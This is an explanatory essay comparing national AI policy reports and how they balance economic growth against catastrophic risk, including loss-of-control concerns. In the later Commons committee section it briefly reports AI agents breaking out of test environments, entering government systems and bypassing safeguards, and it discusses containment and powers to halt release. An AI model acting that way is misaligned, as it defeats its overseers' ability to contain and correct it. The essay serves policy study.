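# How national AI policy reports weigh economic opportunity against catastrophic risk when recommending institutions

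## What national AI policy reports are and how they reach their recommendations

A national AI policy report advises one country's government on artificial intelligence. It may be the government's own strategy, the findings of a parliamentary inquiry, or a study by outsiders whom ministers appointed or paid. Canada published what is widely regarded as the first national AI strategy in 2017, and other countries soon followed. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, 2026) found that 95 of 205 states had a strategy by the end of 2025 and another 30 were working on one.

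Nearly all of these reports promise economic benefits, and some also warn that the most capable systems could kill large numbers of people or escape human control. The reports then recommend a public body in response, ranging from a small testing institute to a regulator with the power to stop a company. Both the benefits and the dangers affect that choice, but it is often hard to tell from the text how a report weighs one against the other.

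### Who writes the reports, and what they commit a government to

A strategy has the most authority because ministers publish it as their own policy. For Canada's latest, AI for All, released in June 2026, ministers drew on more than 11,000 public submissions and a task force of 28 experts, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. The strategy includes more than C$2 billion of spending, though Global Government Forum's *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty* (2026) noted that it mixes new measures with ones the government had already announced. The Canadian Press, in CFJC Today's *5 things you need to know about Canada’s new AI strategy* (2026), called it "light on timelines and details".

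The firmest commitments in a national strategy are usually funding and targets. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) points out that a government can allocate resources through a strategy without giving anyone enforceable rights. Voluntary guidance can be more detailed than a law and still carry no penalty for companies that ignore it. Imposing duties on companies generally requires legislation, and a parliament may leave the details to later rules. Executive policy is also easy to reverse. In January 2025 the incoming US administration revoked Executive Order 14110, which had directed federal work on AI safety, and ordered a new plan centred on American leadership.

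Parliamentary inquiries are independent of ministers but have very little power over them. In the UK, each government department has a House of Commons select committee of up to 11 members, who choose a subject, take written and oral evidence and publish their findings. The government has undertaken to reply within two months where it can, according to UK Parliament's *Select Committees*, but this is only a convention. When an MP complained in June 2026 that the health department had ignored a committee's witnesses, the Chair answered that there was "no power to compel" a response, according to *Point of Order* in Hansard, the official record of debates.

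Australian governments have long been slow to answer parliamentary committees. The Australian Senate resolved in 1973 that governments should answer its committees within three months, but five years later only one reply had met the terms of the resolution. A Senate committee on adopting AI reported in November 2024, and the government's response is dated March 2026, sixteen months later (Australian Government, 2026). So an inquiry can at most oblige a government to explain itself, and the explanation may take a long time. But an inquiry does reliably put evidence on the public record, including some from witnesses who disagree with the committee.

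Ministers can also appoint a commission or a single adviser. The advice is not binding until they accept it, but they can accept it quickly and in full. The UK government published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, by the technology investor Matt Clifford, in January 2025 and accepted all 50 of its recommendations. Prabhakar and colleagues describe the plan as covering computing power, data, skills and the state's own use of AI, but not including a general AI law. Ministers choose the adviser and set the question, which presumably makes the advice easier to accept.

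A study that a government buys from an outside firm is less closely tied to government policy. The US State Department paid the company Gladstone AI for a study of catastrophic risks from advanced AI, published in 2024 with a notice that its contents do not represent the department's views. The firm could therefore recommend drastic measures without committing the department to them.

Scientific assessments are a separate kind of report that national reports can use as evidence. The best known is the *International AI Safety Report*, which a large group of researchers prepares under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It describes what AI systems can do, what harm could follow and how well the known precautions work, but leaves the choice of policy to governments.

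### Frontier AI, catastrophic risk, institutes and regulators

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the models it covers keep changing. Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass deaths or the breakdown of vital systems. Such harm could come from misuse, for instance if someone used a model to help make a biological weapon, or from loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Some authors speak of existential risk, which is narrower. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) uses the term to cover threats to humanity's existence, humanity's lasting disempowerment, or a collapse too severe to recover from.

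An AI safety institute is a government body that tests and studies advanced AI, usually without power to enforce rules. The UK's institute, founded in 2023 and renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025, depends on developers' voluntary cooperation. A regulator, by contrast, has legal power to demand information, set conditions, impose penalties or stop an activity.

Institutes also differ in which risks they study. South Korea includes loss of control in its institute's mandate. The US equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, works mainly on cybersecurity and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026). A recommendation to set up "an AI safety institute" therefore doesn't settle what the institute will study, or even whether it will study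 the risk that prompted the recommendation.

### The four steps

Reports that recommend a new institution tend to argue first that AI offers a benefit, then that it poses a danger, and then that existing arrangements leave a gap, which the new institution would fill. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the UK's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, uses "The prize", "The peril" and "The gaps" as headings.

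A report needs separate evidence for AI's economic benefits, its risks, the gaps in existing law, and the need for a new institution. Large benefits don't imply small risks, and existing law may already cover a real risk. Where the law falls short, the cheapest fix may be to amend it or give an existing body a bigger budget.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) is a useful UK example of this, partly because the danger it deals with is not catastrophic, so the reasoning is easier to check. Its summary says only briefly that AI could bring growth and some benefits for rights. The committee of MPs and peers heard about sexualised deepfakes of women and girls, the profiling of prisoners in ways that fall hardest on Black and Minority Ethnic people, and software that flags workers for discipline without reasonable cause. It described a patchy body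 of law and many regulators with no single body to coordinate them, and it recommended one independent oversight body, set up by statute. ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* lists the powers the committee wants this body to have, including codes of practice, transparency requirements and sanctions.

The danger is the best supported of these claims, since these uses already exist. The gap is more doubtful because of evidence from the committee's own witnesses. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reported on the evidence given in February 2026 by officials from the Equality and Human Rights Commission, the Information Commissioner's Office and the communications regulator Ofcom. They said that equality law already dealt with most AI discrimination, but that they lacked money. The Commission's budget had stood at £17.1 million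 since 2012, which its chair said amounted to a 35% cut. The witnesses wanted a body to coordinate the existing regulators, at least 13 of which have some responsibility for AI, and opposed a single super-regulator.

If they are right, the committee could have judged the danger correctly and still have picked an expensive remedy. But the same evidence also supports a new body in one respect. These three regulators act on how organisations use AI. None of them can refuse a new AI product or approve it in advance, and extra funding would not change that. So the case for a new body is weakest for harms that a court or regulator can put right afterwards, and strongest for harms that someone has to prevent before a model is released.

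Catastrophic risk belongs in the second group, because nobody can compensate for mass deaths after the event. Evidence for the danger is also harder to find. For loss of control, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* finds only "weak plausibility", so it recommends only sustained research and better measurement. Anyone who uses the same evidence to argue for a regulator with the power to halt a model must also defend a further premise, such as that waiting for better evidence would be too dangerous. That premise may well be true.

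The claimed economic gain deserves the same scrutiny. The Government of Canada's *Overview of Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* states that the strategy will raise business use of AI from about 12% to 60% by 2034 and boost the economy by nearly $200 billion. Both figures are goals that ministers hope to reach if the programme works, and a reader who doubts the target for business use has reason to doubt the economic gain too.

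### What comparisons of national strategies have found

Several researchers have catalogued the contents of large numbers of national AI strategies. In *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies*, Azin and Zandhessami (2025) sorted governments' aims into 12 categories. They found economic competitiveness in 95% of strategies, scientific leadership in 90%, ethical or responsible AI in 85% and national security in 45%. Two people coded every document independently, and their agreement was 0.78 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

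The coding looks careful enough, though the sample is a bigger worry. Azin and Zandhessami say they sampled "15-20" strategies from 2017 to 2025, but their list has 20 entries, none later than September 2021. With 20 documents, 95% is 19 and 45% is nine. They also report that strategies became more balanced between 2021 and 2025, but at most three of the listed documents, those of Brazil, Australia and the UK, can support that trend.

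Faveri and Bhasin studied a larger set of 74 national strategies and three regional ones. They read the documents to list goals, approaches and principles, then recorded whether each item was present in each strategy and kept the supporting text. Support for national research appeared in 71 of the 74 national strategies, ethical use of AI in 68 and the ambition to become an AI leader in 59. Human rights appeared as a goal in 23 and national security in 15. Fewer than 30 strategies took a legislative or regulatory approach.

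The figure for national security is 45% in the older study and about 20% in the newer one. The two teams used different samples and definitions, so the difference doesn't show that governments lost interest. Faveri and Bhasin suggest another reason for the low figure is that many countries have separate security strategies, where AI may appear instead.

Both studies support the claim that governments almost always present AI as an economic opportunity. They reveal much less about how governments regard catastrophe, because neither has a category for catastrophic risk or loss of control. The nearest items in Faveri and Bhasin's list are broad ones such as "Ensure Safety and Security", so a government that warned of engineered pandemics could receive the same mark as one that promised reliable software for its tax office. Also, 51 of the 74 strategies date from 2022 or earlier, so most were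 written before or around the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and long before today's frontier models.

*Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) addressed the question more directly by examining fewer documents and rating what they emphasised. It covered 13 African strategies, the African Union's strategy, and 35 speeches and public statements. Every strategy scored high on economic development. Only Nigeria's and Morocco's scored high on safety, and six of the 13 scored low. When governments discussed safety, they mostly meant disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and lost jobs, and gave little attention to risks from increasingly capable frontier systems.

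One reading is that poor countries sensibly put electricity and hospitals first. Iluobe and Selvan partly agree but argue that many of the harms are already here. Their ratings also depend on the document. They rate Ethiopia's strategy medium to high on safety, but its leaders' speeches low.

Prabhakar and colleagues propose a stricter test, in which an assessor scores each provision from 1 to 5. A provision that acknowledges a risk but names nobody to deal with it gets a 2. A 5 requires a responsible body, a procedure and, where relevant, enforcement. A simple count of mentions would treat the two alike. The assessor also looks at all of a country's laws, strategies, mandates and budgets together. This matters in the British case because someone who read only the AI Opportunities Action Plan would learn about adoption and could miss that AISI exists to study the most serious risks.

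Even this method covers only what is on paper. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026) reviews research on national strategies and concludes that policy texts are a better guide to intentions than to implementation. Intentions are also hard to infer from a list of topics. To judge how seriously a government took a risk, a reader would want to know what it was willing to give up to reduce that risk, such as public money, some speed of adoption or the goodwill of a large developer.

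## The view that growth and technological lead should come first

Many governments and their advisers would give up very little growth to reduce the risks of AI. Most of them accept that the technology is dangerous, but they think falling behind would also be a severe harm and is much more likely than catastrophe.

The strongest version of the argument starts with what happens if a government does nothing. A country that adopts AI late grows more slowly, so it has less money for hospitals and defence, and it ends up buying the technology from foreign companies on their terms. These losses happen by default, without an accident or an attack, and they get worse every year, whereas a catastrophe may never happen.

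Existing law also does much of what people want new AI rules to do. Equality law already covers most discrimination by AI, as British regulators told the human rights committee, and Australia's National AI Plan relied on existing law for much the same reason. Passing a new law too early may do lasting damage by favouring companies that are already large. They are best able to comply with it and to advise officials on the drafting, whereas a start-up with ten staff cannot easily spare two of them for paperwork.

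This view has two versions, which can lead to different policies. In the first, based on prosperity, a country wants AI because it raises living standards, and loses nothing when its neighbours get richer too. In the second, based on rivalry, a country cares about its position relative to other states. Suppose a safety test delayed every new American model by six months. Someone who cares about prosperity would weigh the benefits lost to the delay against the harm the test prevents. Someone who cares about rivalry would ask whether Chinese companies had to run the test too. If they did not, even a very good test might look like a mistake, but if they did, the delay would not set America back relative to China.

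### The House of Lords committee and the pivot to safety

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) probably makes the most careful case for prosperity. The committee heard 41 expert witnesses and looked three years ahead at large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It concluded that the government had become too preoccupied with a narrow idea of safety. Its chair, Baroness Stowell, warned that the UK could miss "a potential AI goldrush", according to the law firm Burges Salmon's commentary, *Large language models and generative AI House of Lords report*.

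The committee based much of its case on what ministers did in 2023. In April they announced £100 million for a taskforce to build up British AI capabilities and encourage the adoption of safe models. By November they had turned it into the AI Safety Institute, with a budget of about £400 million to the end of the decade, and left the work on public-sector adoption with the department. They also disbanded the AI Council, whose job included promoting the use of AI in business, and the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. Meanwhile, the central team meant to help some 90 regulators cope with AI had 23 staff.

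Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, said the work remained balanced even though the rhetoric had changed. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the taskforce, thought the government had to deal with urgent security questions before it could really start on the opportunities. The committee was unconvinced and feared that the UK would fall behind its competitors and come to depend on a few foreign companies for a critical technology.

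It also argued that a country cannot lead on safety for long without a strong AI industry. Moez Draief, managing director of Mozilla.ai, told the committee that people often pick up the skills needed for AI safety by working on commercial models. The Royal Academy of Engineering warned that a country that lagged in development would lose influence over international standards. This is a good argument, since an institute that can't hire people who have built models will struggle to test them. But safety work can also strengthen a country's position in AI. In the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), Matt Clifford cited the safety institute as a success in attracting top talent and as a growing source of British influence abroad.

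The committee distinguished catastrophic risk from existential risk. It defined a catastrophe as an event on the scale of 1,000 deaths or £10 billion of damage, for example from an engineered pathogen, a destructive cyber-attack or the collapse of a power or water system. It judged this unlikely within three years but could not rule it out, and it was uneasy that experts had not agreed on any warning signs. It called concerns about existential risk exaggerated. It was almost certain that no existential disaster would happen within three years, and thought one highly unlikely within ten.

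The evidence for the ten-year forecast was thin. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the committee that language models could not construct and carry out long-term plans, which an AI system would seem to need in order to overcome human resistance. But he could not say with any certainty that fixing such shortcomings would take more than 20 years. Part of what he thought was missing has arrived much sooner. *US leadership in the age of AI* (2026), from a commission at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, describes the rapid spread of AI agents that perform complex, multi-step tasks. The Lords committee had suggested that autonomous planning might be a particular reason for further safeguards, so the same reasoning, applied to today's systems, would probably lead to a more cautious conclusion than it did in 2024.

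On existing law, the committee backed the government's plan to rely on sector regulators. It rejected an extensive act aimed only at language models, because the technology was too new and the act might accidentally stifle innovation. But when it wrote to ten regulators, it found that several were badly prepared. The medicines regulator had one and a half full-time posts for AI governance specialists, and the regulators of exams and solicitors had none. Some could not make developers hand over the information they needed. Existing law can govern most uses of AI only if regulators can enforce it, so the committee wanted the main regulators to have standard powers of investigation and meaningful penalties.

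The committee also worried about rules that entrench large firms. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in start-ups, had warned against letting big AI businesses use speculative claims about risk to build a "government-protected cartel". The firm has an obvious interest in making this argument, but the big developers have interests too, and the committee noted that many of the calls for more testing came from them. It recommended making competition an explicit aim of AI policy and suggested that officials measure how each new standard affects competition.

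This concern is strongest as an objection to broad rules that apply to every small business. A test that applies only to the few most capable models mainly affects companies that are already huge, though it could still hurt a challenger that publishes its models openly.

### Clifford's asymmetric bet

Within a year, British policy was again emphasising opportunity. In his plan, Clifford wanted ministers to ask whether each measure helps people trying to do new and ambitious things. He admitted that nobody knows what AI will look like in ten years, but argued that investing is an "asymmetric bet" that leaves the country better off whether or not progress slows. If it slows, the country still gains from using today's systems and from its investment in infrastructure and skills. If it continues, a country with a stake in advanced AI can shape the future of science and work, while other countries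 have to live with decisions made abroad.

Clifford makes a fairly persuasive case for investment, although he says little about the chance that the UK pays for expensive computing power and then doesn't need it. His argument is much weaker on safety, because he leaves out the possibility that progress continues and the technology itself does terrible harm, both to countries with a stake in it and to countries without one. Someone could accept his whole case for investment and still want a regulator with the power to stop a model.

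The plan's main new institution is a unit called UK Sovereign AI, which would invest in AI companies, find them sites for computing and give them access to valuable public data. In exchange, the UK would get a share of the economic gains and some influence over the governance of frontier AI. Clifford modelled the unit on the agencies that directed industrial policy in Japan and Singapore in the 1960s. He also cited an estimate, from a study of Google's impact in the UK, that AI adoption could add £400 billion to the economy by 2030. In its response to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, the UK government agreed to expand public computing capacity at least 20-fold by 2030.

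His ideas for regulators are more unusual. Each regulator would have to publish a report every year on how it had enabled innovation and growth through AI. If that proved insufficient, ministers should consider a central body with a higher tolerance for risk. This body could override a sector's rules to license trials of AI products, and it would take on the liability if something went wrong. Presumably he thinks a regulator gets blamed for an accident but gets no credit for a useful product that arrives early.

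*What is the impact of the new "AI Opportunities Action Plan"*, a commentary by the law firm Bird & Bird, slightly overstated the change when it concluded that regulators' focus had moved from regulating AI to promoting it. Clifford suggested trying the central body at small scale first, and he wanted more money for regulators to build expertise. He also thought that well-designed rules could speed adoption by giving businesses the confidence to invest. But he wanted regulators to consider what is lost through delay, which many of them have had little reason to do.

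### Catching up in Africa

The argument that countries must avoid falling behind is easiest to make for poorer countries, because they are already behind. Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said in 2026, "Our slumber worries me more than AI". Iluobe and Selvan found that most African strategies put economic development ahead of safety, and they write of a "catch-up imperative". Nigeria's government links AI to its ambition for a trillion-dollar economy, and Rwanda's presents the country as a hub for the continent. Many policymakers hope that AI will let their countries skip stages of development, much as mobile phones did, and some evidence from healthcare, farming and finance supports this.

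Some people who put development first think other needs come before AI. The Nigerian businessman Tony Elumelu has argued that Africa "should not even talk about AI" while people lack electricity. That is a reasonable worry about the strategies themselves, since data centres need reliable power.

Iluobe and Selvan also dispute the idea that poor countries are sensible to leave safety until later. They argue that large technology companies influence which issues governments treat as important, so outsiders partly set these countries' priorities. This may be true, but a finance minister whose voters have no electricity has strong reason to put growth first even without that influence.

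Iluobe and Selvan's own classification of risks suggests a better defence. The risks they call proximate, such as disinformation and the misuse of surveillance, come from AI systems already in use, and national law can deal with many of them. Structural risks include the concentration of power in a few companies or states, and advanced systems that pursue goals at odds with human welfare. Iluobe and Selvan think national governments cannot manage these risks alone because they cross borders. If so, Zambia would lose growth by adopting AI more slowly, and would do little to protect itself from a dangerous frontier model.

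This defence gives Zambia no reason to neglect disinformation, which its government can do something about, or to stay out of international negotiations on the larger risks. The strategies also seem to contain institutional detail in general. Iluobe and Selvan rate 12 of the 13 national strategies as substantive on matters such as implementation, monitoring and enforcement, but they found very few mechanisms for the longer-term risks in any of them.

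### The version about rivalry

Arguments about prosperity and arguments about rivalry sometimes overlap. In the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On*, the technology secretary calls AI a key driver of "economic strength and hard power". But the fullest statements of the case for staying ahead of a rival come from the United States.

Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a bipartisan group of 15 technologists, officials, executives and academics. In the letter that opens NSCAI's 2021 *Final Report*, Schmidt and his vice chair, Robert Work, told Congress and the President that America was not prepared to defend itself or compete in the AI era. They took seriously China's ambition to become the world's AI leader within a decade.

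Schmidt and Work expected states, criminals and terrorists to use AI for cyber-attacks and cheap "smart weapons", and they feared that AI tools would be the weapons of first resort in future conflicts. Unlike those who want to slow AI down, they thought the country could not defend itself against these threats without using AI everywhere itself.

This reasoning works well for some threats, such as cyberattacks, where a defender with better AI can find and repair a software flaw before an attacker discovers it. The reasoning works badly for loss of control, because the danger comes from a country's own system and a race with China would leave less time to check that system.

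Schmidt and Work also cared about which country leads in AI. They saw China's use of AI for surveillance and repression as a chilling precedent, and wanted democracies to set the norms for the technology. If they were right about what Chinese leadership would mean, an American lead is worth something even if it never makes Americans richer, though it is hard to say how much it is worth or how large a lead would be enough.

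The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's 2021 Final Report proposed a Technology Competitiveness Council to write a national strategy for AI and related technologies. It compared the council with the National Security Council, which the government had created to deal with the problems of the post-war world. The report also called for a Digital Service Academy and a civilian reserve to supply technical talent, and for $40 billion to expand federal AI research, which it described as a "modest down payment". It sought about $35 billion more to revive American chipmaking because a single plant, separated from China by 110 miles of water, made the vast majority of the most advanced chips. As a precedent for this spending, it cited the interstate highways, to which Congress committed $10 billion in 1956, or about $96 billion in 2021 money.

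To explain the hurry, Schmidt and Work quoted Henry Kissinger, who thought that statesmen have the most freedom to act when they know the least. It's a fair point, but it also supports early safeguards, whose advocates argue that by the time the evidence of danger is clear, it may be too late to act.

President Trump made rivalry official policy in July 2025, when he called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). The plan's introduction, which CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025) reprints with comments from the think tank's researchers, justifies this goal on the grounds that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and reap broad economic and military benefits. *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"*, a commentary by the law firm McDermott Will & Emery, describes the plan as a set of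 nonbinding policy goals.

Schmidt and Work had wanted a new council and a great deal of money, while the Trump administration mainly wanted to remove obstacles to AI. The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), included in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, calls for the White House budget office to work with every federal agency to find and repeal rules that unnecessarily hinder AI. Officials would also review investigations that the Federal Trade Commission, which regulates consumer protection and competition, had begun under President Biden. States with burdensome AI laws could lose federal money for AI. The administration promised not to interfere with "prudent" state laws, but it described these only as laws that do not unduly restrict innovation, so cautious states cannot be sure which laws qualify.

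The administration also encouraged companies to release open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Its reasons were partly strategic, since such models could become global standards and it wanted them to be American. Wide distribution was therefore a large part of the attraction, which puts international competition in direct conflict with caution. Google DeepMind had told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that nobody can reverse the spread of a model's capabilities once the model is openly available. The committee thought a ban would be disproportionate and probably ineffective, but it wanted new ways to identify and track released models.

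### American policy in 2026

Congress was still examining the plan in January 2026, when the House Science Committee (2026) prepared a hearing on it. The commission at the Atlantic Council was also at work then, having started in October 2025, and it finished in June 2026. Two Republican and two Democratic members of Congress were its honorary co-chairs. The commission shared the administration's premise that the United States must keep its lead, but it was more worried than the administration about what the newest models could do. Developers released about 18 frontier models during the commission's eight months of work. The commission thought that some of them, such as Anthropic's Mythos, were changing global security, and that cybersecurity was the urgent problem.

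The commission recommended a durable federal framework that would sort AI into tiers of risk and cover transparency, data and incident reporting. It also proposed a national scorecard to track the country's progress and treated public trust as a precondition for competing effectively. It presented its advice as building on the government's existing work. Still, a federal framework with tiers of risk is quite different from a campaign against red tape. A year after the Action Plan, people who fully shared its goal were asking for rules that would outlast one administration.

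Thirteen of the 19 commissioners worked for technology companies, including Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and the chip designers NVIDIA and AMD. None represented a university. Atlantic Council staff and contributors wrote the text, and the Council requires its donors to accept that it controls the conclusions. But these companies have a large stake in the details of the recommendations. For instance, the commission called for "calibrated" export controls, and a company that sells chips abroad may interpret that word according to its own interests.

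The membership makes the advice on governance hard to interpret. Companies don't usually ask to be required to report their own accidents, so the request may be a sign that they take the danger seriously. It could also be an example of what Andreessen Horowitz warned the Lords about, since a framework that costs Microsoft very little may be expensive for a start-up. A reader would need to know where the tiers begin and which companies fall into them to judge which explanation is right.

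### Do these governments and advisers ignore catastrophe?

Most people who put growth first do not ignore catastrophic risk, and the Lords committee is the clearest example. It wanted mandatory safety tests for high-risk, high-impact models, backed by powers to make developers follow safety recommendations and to suspend a release. If a model posed a credible threat to public safety, its proposals would also have let the authorities order a recall or have websites take the model down.

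The committee's reasons were practical. The UK's agreements with developers were voluntary, and the turmoil at OpenAI in late 2023 had shown that the people who make such promises can suddenly lose their positions. The UK had no testing agreement with any Chinese company. Some regulators could order recalls of other products, but none had powers designed for large language models.

The committee asked the AI Safety Institute to develop the tests but did not decide which body would hold the powers. Those powers would almost certainly need legislation. This is slightly at odds with the committee's reluctance to legislate, though a short act covering a few very capable models would be narrower than the extensive legislation it rejected.

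Clifford asked the government to keep expanding the institute's research on testing models, the basic science of safety and society's resilience, and to explain quickly how it would regulate frontier models. The Atlantic Council commission wanted stronger federal cybersecurity institutions and closer cooperation with companies on the risks from new models. Nigeria's strategy includes a formal framework for assessing risks, according to Iluobe and Selvan, and Morocco's government has stressed the dangers of advanced AI more than any other African government. Schmidt and Work's letter is mainly about security against adversaries, with measures such as secure digital infrastructure and a chip supply that China cannot cut off.

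The American plan contains more safety research than its rhetoric suggests. In the text that AGORA reproduces, the administration acknowledges that experts often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. It proposes a research programme under the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency to study how models work internally, how to control them and how to make them resist attack. Academics would also test AI systems for security weaknesses, and federal agencies would invest in the science of evaluation. The Commerce Department's testing centre would take part in much of this work. AGORA's summary also lists national security assessments and biosecurity measures.

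The administration says it is funding the research programme because the armed forces can't easily rely on systems whose behaviour they cannot predict. This differs somewhat from concern about catastrophe, but methods for understanding a model work equally well whatever the motive for funding them. The motive could matter later if officials lost interest in dangers that did not hinder the technology's use.

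A fairer criticism is that most of this work would help a government learn that a model is dangerous without giving it any new power to stop the release. Clifford hinted at a reply when he said that any new regulation should make it a top priority to preserve the trust and collaboration the UK's institute had built. Developers let the institute test models before release voluntarily, and they might be less forthcoming with a body that could block a launch. The Lords committee also welcomed that cooperation, but thought it naive to believe that voluntary agreements would be enough in the long term.

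## The view that safeguards are a condition of growth

The idea that good rules can speed adoption was a small part of Clifford's case, but a House of Commons committee and the Canadian government have since made it central to theirs. They argue that a country gains little from AI unless people use it widely, which they won't do unless they trust it. Trust, they say, requires safeguards, ideally ones that someone independent of the developer can check. If they are right, a government that skimps on safeguards to speed up economic growth will probably slow it.

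### How safeguards could lead to growth

The claim about wide use is especially plausible for countries like Britain and Canada. Most of the leading models are American or Chinese, so other countries have to get most of their benefit from using them. A Sheffield steelmaker gains nothing from a very capable model until the firm changes how it works. The Government of Canada estimates that only about 8% of small and medium-sized Canadian firms have adopted AI, compared with 26% in Germany.

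Trust matters because most buyers cannot judge an AI product for themselves. Suppose a garage with four staff is considering letting an AI agent handle its invoices. The owner would want to know how often the agent makes mistakes, whether it leaks customers' details and who pays if it does. Unlike a bank, the garage can't hire specialists to find out, so it will probably wait. The Commons committee expected safeguards to give confidence to small firms in particular, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

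Any developer can promise that its product is safe, and customers have no way to tell the careful developers from the careless ones. Accidents also damage the reputations of companies that had nothing to do with them, because someone who reads that an AI agent deleted a hospital's records may not notice whose agent it was. Since the company at fault suffers only part of the damage, it has too little reason to prevent accidents. Supporters of this view therefore favour compulsory rules and outside checks over leaving each company to protect its own reputation.

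Some developers make a similar argument. In September 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called for a safety framework "so that Americans can have confidence in the technology", according to LBC's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to face MPs amid AI safety concerns*. He thought a major accident could make the United States lose its lead over China. People who care mainly about rivalry with China can therefore accept the argument, at least if they think accidents are likely.

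Not every safeguard is good for growth, and a rule that costs a lot and reassures nobody would slow it. British governments have made loose claims about regulation and growth before. In *Merging of regulators should be considered as businesses struggle with complexity*, which covers regulation in general, the Public Accounts Committee complained that ministers had "all but asserted that regulation can deliver growth, without explaining how". The argument from trust offers an explanation, but its strength depends on how much trust really affects adoption.

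### The prize and the peril in *Guardrails for growth*

The fullest version of the argument is *Guardrails for growth*, which the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published on 18 November 2026. The committee has seven Labour members, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats, and its main job is to scrutinise the business department. Its call for a new regulator is somewhat unexpected. In an earlier report on its priorities for 2026, it had concluded that British regulation "is not working as it should for businesses", according to *Priorities for growth*, a summary by the technology trade association techUK. It had also promised to monitor the government's progress towards cutting the cost of compliance by 25%.

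At that stage the committee was interested in AI mainly because of productivity and jobs. LBC reported that by September it had written to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta that the core issue it had uncovered was trust. On 13 October former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told the committee why they had left over safety concerns, and the committee put their evidence to representatives of the four companies straight afterwards. AISI and senior officials appeared last. The chair, Liam Byrne, said that "we cannot allow AI companies freedom to unleash dangers they cannot control" (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026).

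The committee agreed its report on 10 November, four weeks after that hearing. This is quick for a proposal to create a regulator, although the members could also draw on their earlier work on AI and the workforce. They describe the report as the first in a series.

The committee covers the economic benefits in a single paragraph, which includes an estimate that AI could make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years and a suggestion that the UK could become a world leader in exporting AI assurance, the services that test and certify AI systems. For the export idea, it cites an April hearing of the Business and Trade Committee, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), at which Neil Lawrence and Wendy Hall gave evidence. Assurance exports are a separate way for safety to support growth, because foreign companies could pay British experts to test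 their models whether or not the British public trusts AI. A domestic law requiring independent checks would presumably help by giving British assurance firms their first customers.

The committee's account of the dangers is longer. It cites Ken McCallum, the head of the security service MI5, on rogue actors' interest in using AI for reconnaissance, attack methods and biological weapons. It also qualifies the hope that AI will help defenders by finding software flaws before attackers do. Finding a flaw protects a key service only if somebody can identify the affected systems and install a fix. LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told* reports that Anthropic's representative told the October hearing that the company's Mythos model was finding tens of thousands of vulnerabilities a month. Understaffed public bodies probably cannot repair their systems at anything like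 that rate.

The committee is also worried about open-weight models, many of them Chinese, which are cheap, easy to adopt and hard to control once released. It expects their low price to speed up adoption around the world, and thinks they could become embedded in the British economy. This is awkward for its argument from trust, because if firms take up a model for its price even though it is hard to control, then adoption doesn't always depend on trust. The committee could reply that such growth is fragile, since the firms would be relying on models that may later go badly wrong. But that is a reason not to adopt too quickly, and it doesn't support the claim that a lack of trust slows adoption.

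The committee links AI's risks to its economic opportunities by pointing to recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments, got into government systems and bypassed safeguards. It believes these incidents have already damaged trust.

### The ten gaps

AISI already tests frontier models, and the committee thinks highly of it. But developers cooperate voluntarily, so AISI has no guarantee of seeing a new model before release or hearing about an incident, and nobody has to act if AISI judges a model less safe than the company does. The committee lists ten gaps in the UK's arrangements. Some matter mostly for catastrophic risk and others for ordinary harms such as discrimination, leaked data or faulty advice, though the division below is approximate.

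| Gap | What the UK lacks | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Harms and acceptable risk | Definitions and thresholds for what is unacceptable | Both |
| Access to models | A legal power to obtain them | Mostly catastrophe |
| Verification | Independent checks of developers' safety claims | Both |
| Training, internal use and containment | Sufficient controls before release | Catastrophe |
| Evidence before release | Compulsory safety assessments for high-risk systems, with outside scrutiny | Mostly catastrophe |
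| Incident reporting | A duty to report incidents and near misses | Both |
| Power to stop | Authority to restrict or halt unsafe development and deployment | Mostly catastrophe |
| Irreversible release | Stronger safeguards for models that nobody can recall | Mostly catastrophe |
| Liability and redress | Clear responsibility, and a way for victims to obtain a remedy | Mostly ordinary harm |
| Whistleblowers | Enough protection for staff who raise concerns | Both |

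The Commons committee goes furthest beyond older British proposals in calling for controls on training and internal use. In 2024 the Lords committee wanted powers over a model's release. Those powers would come too late if the model escaped during a test, or if it was given wide access to the developer's systems months before release. The Commons committee therefore wants safeguards to apply during development.

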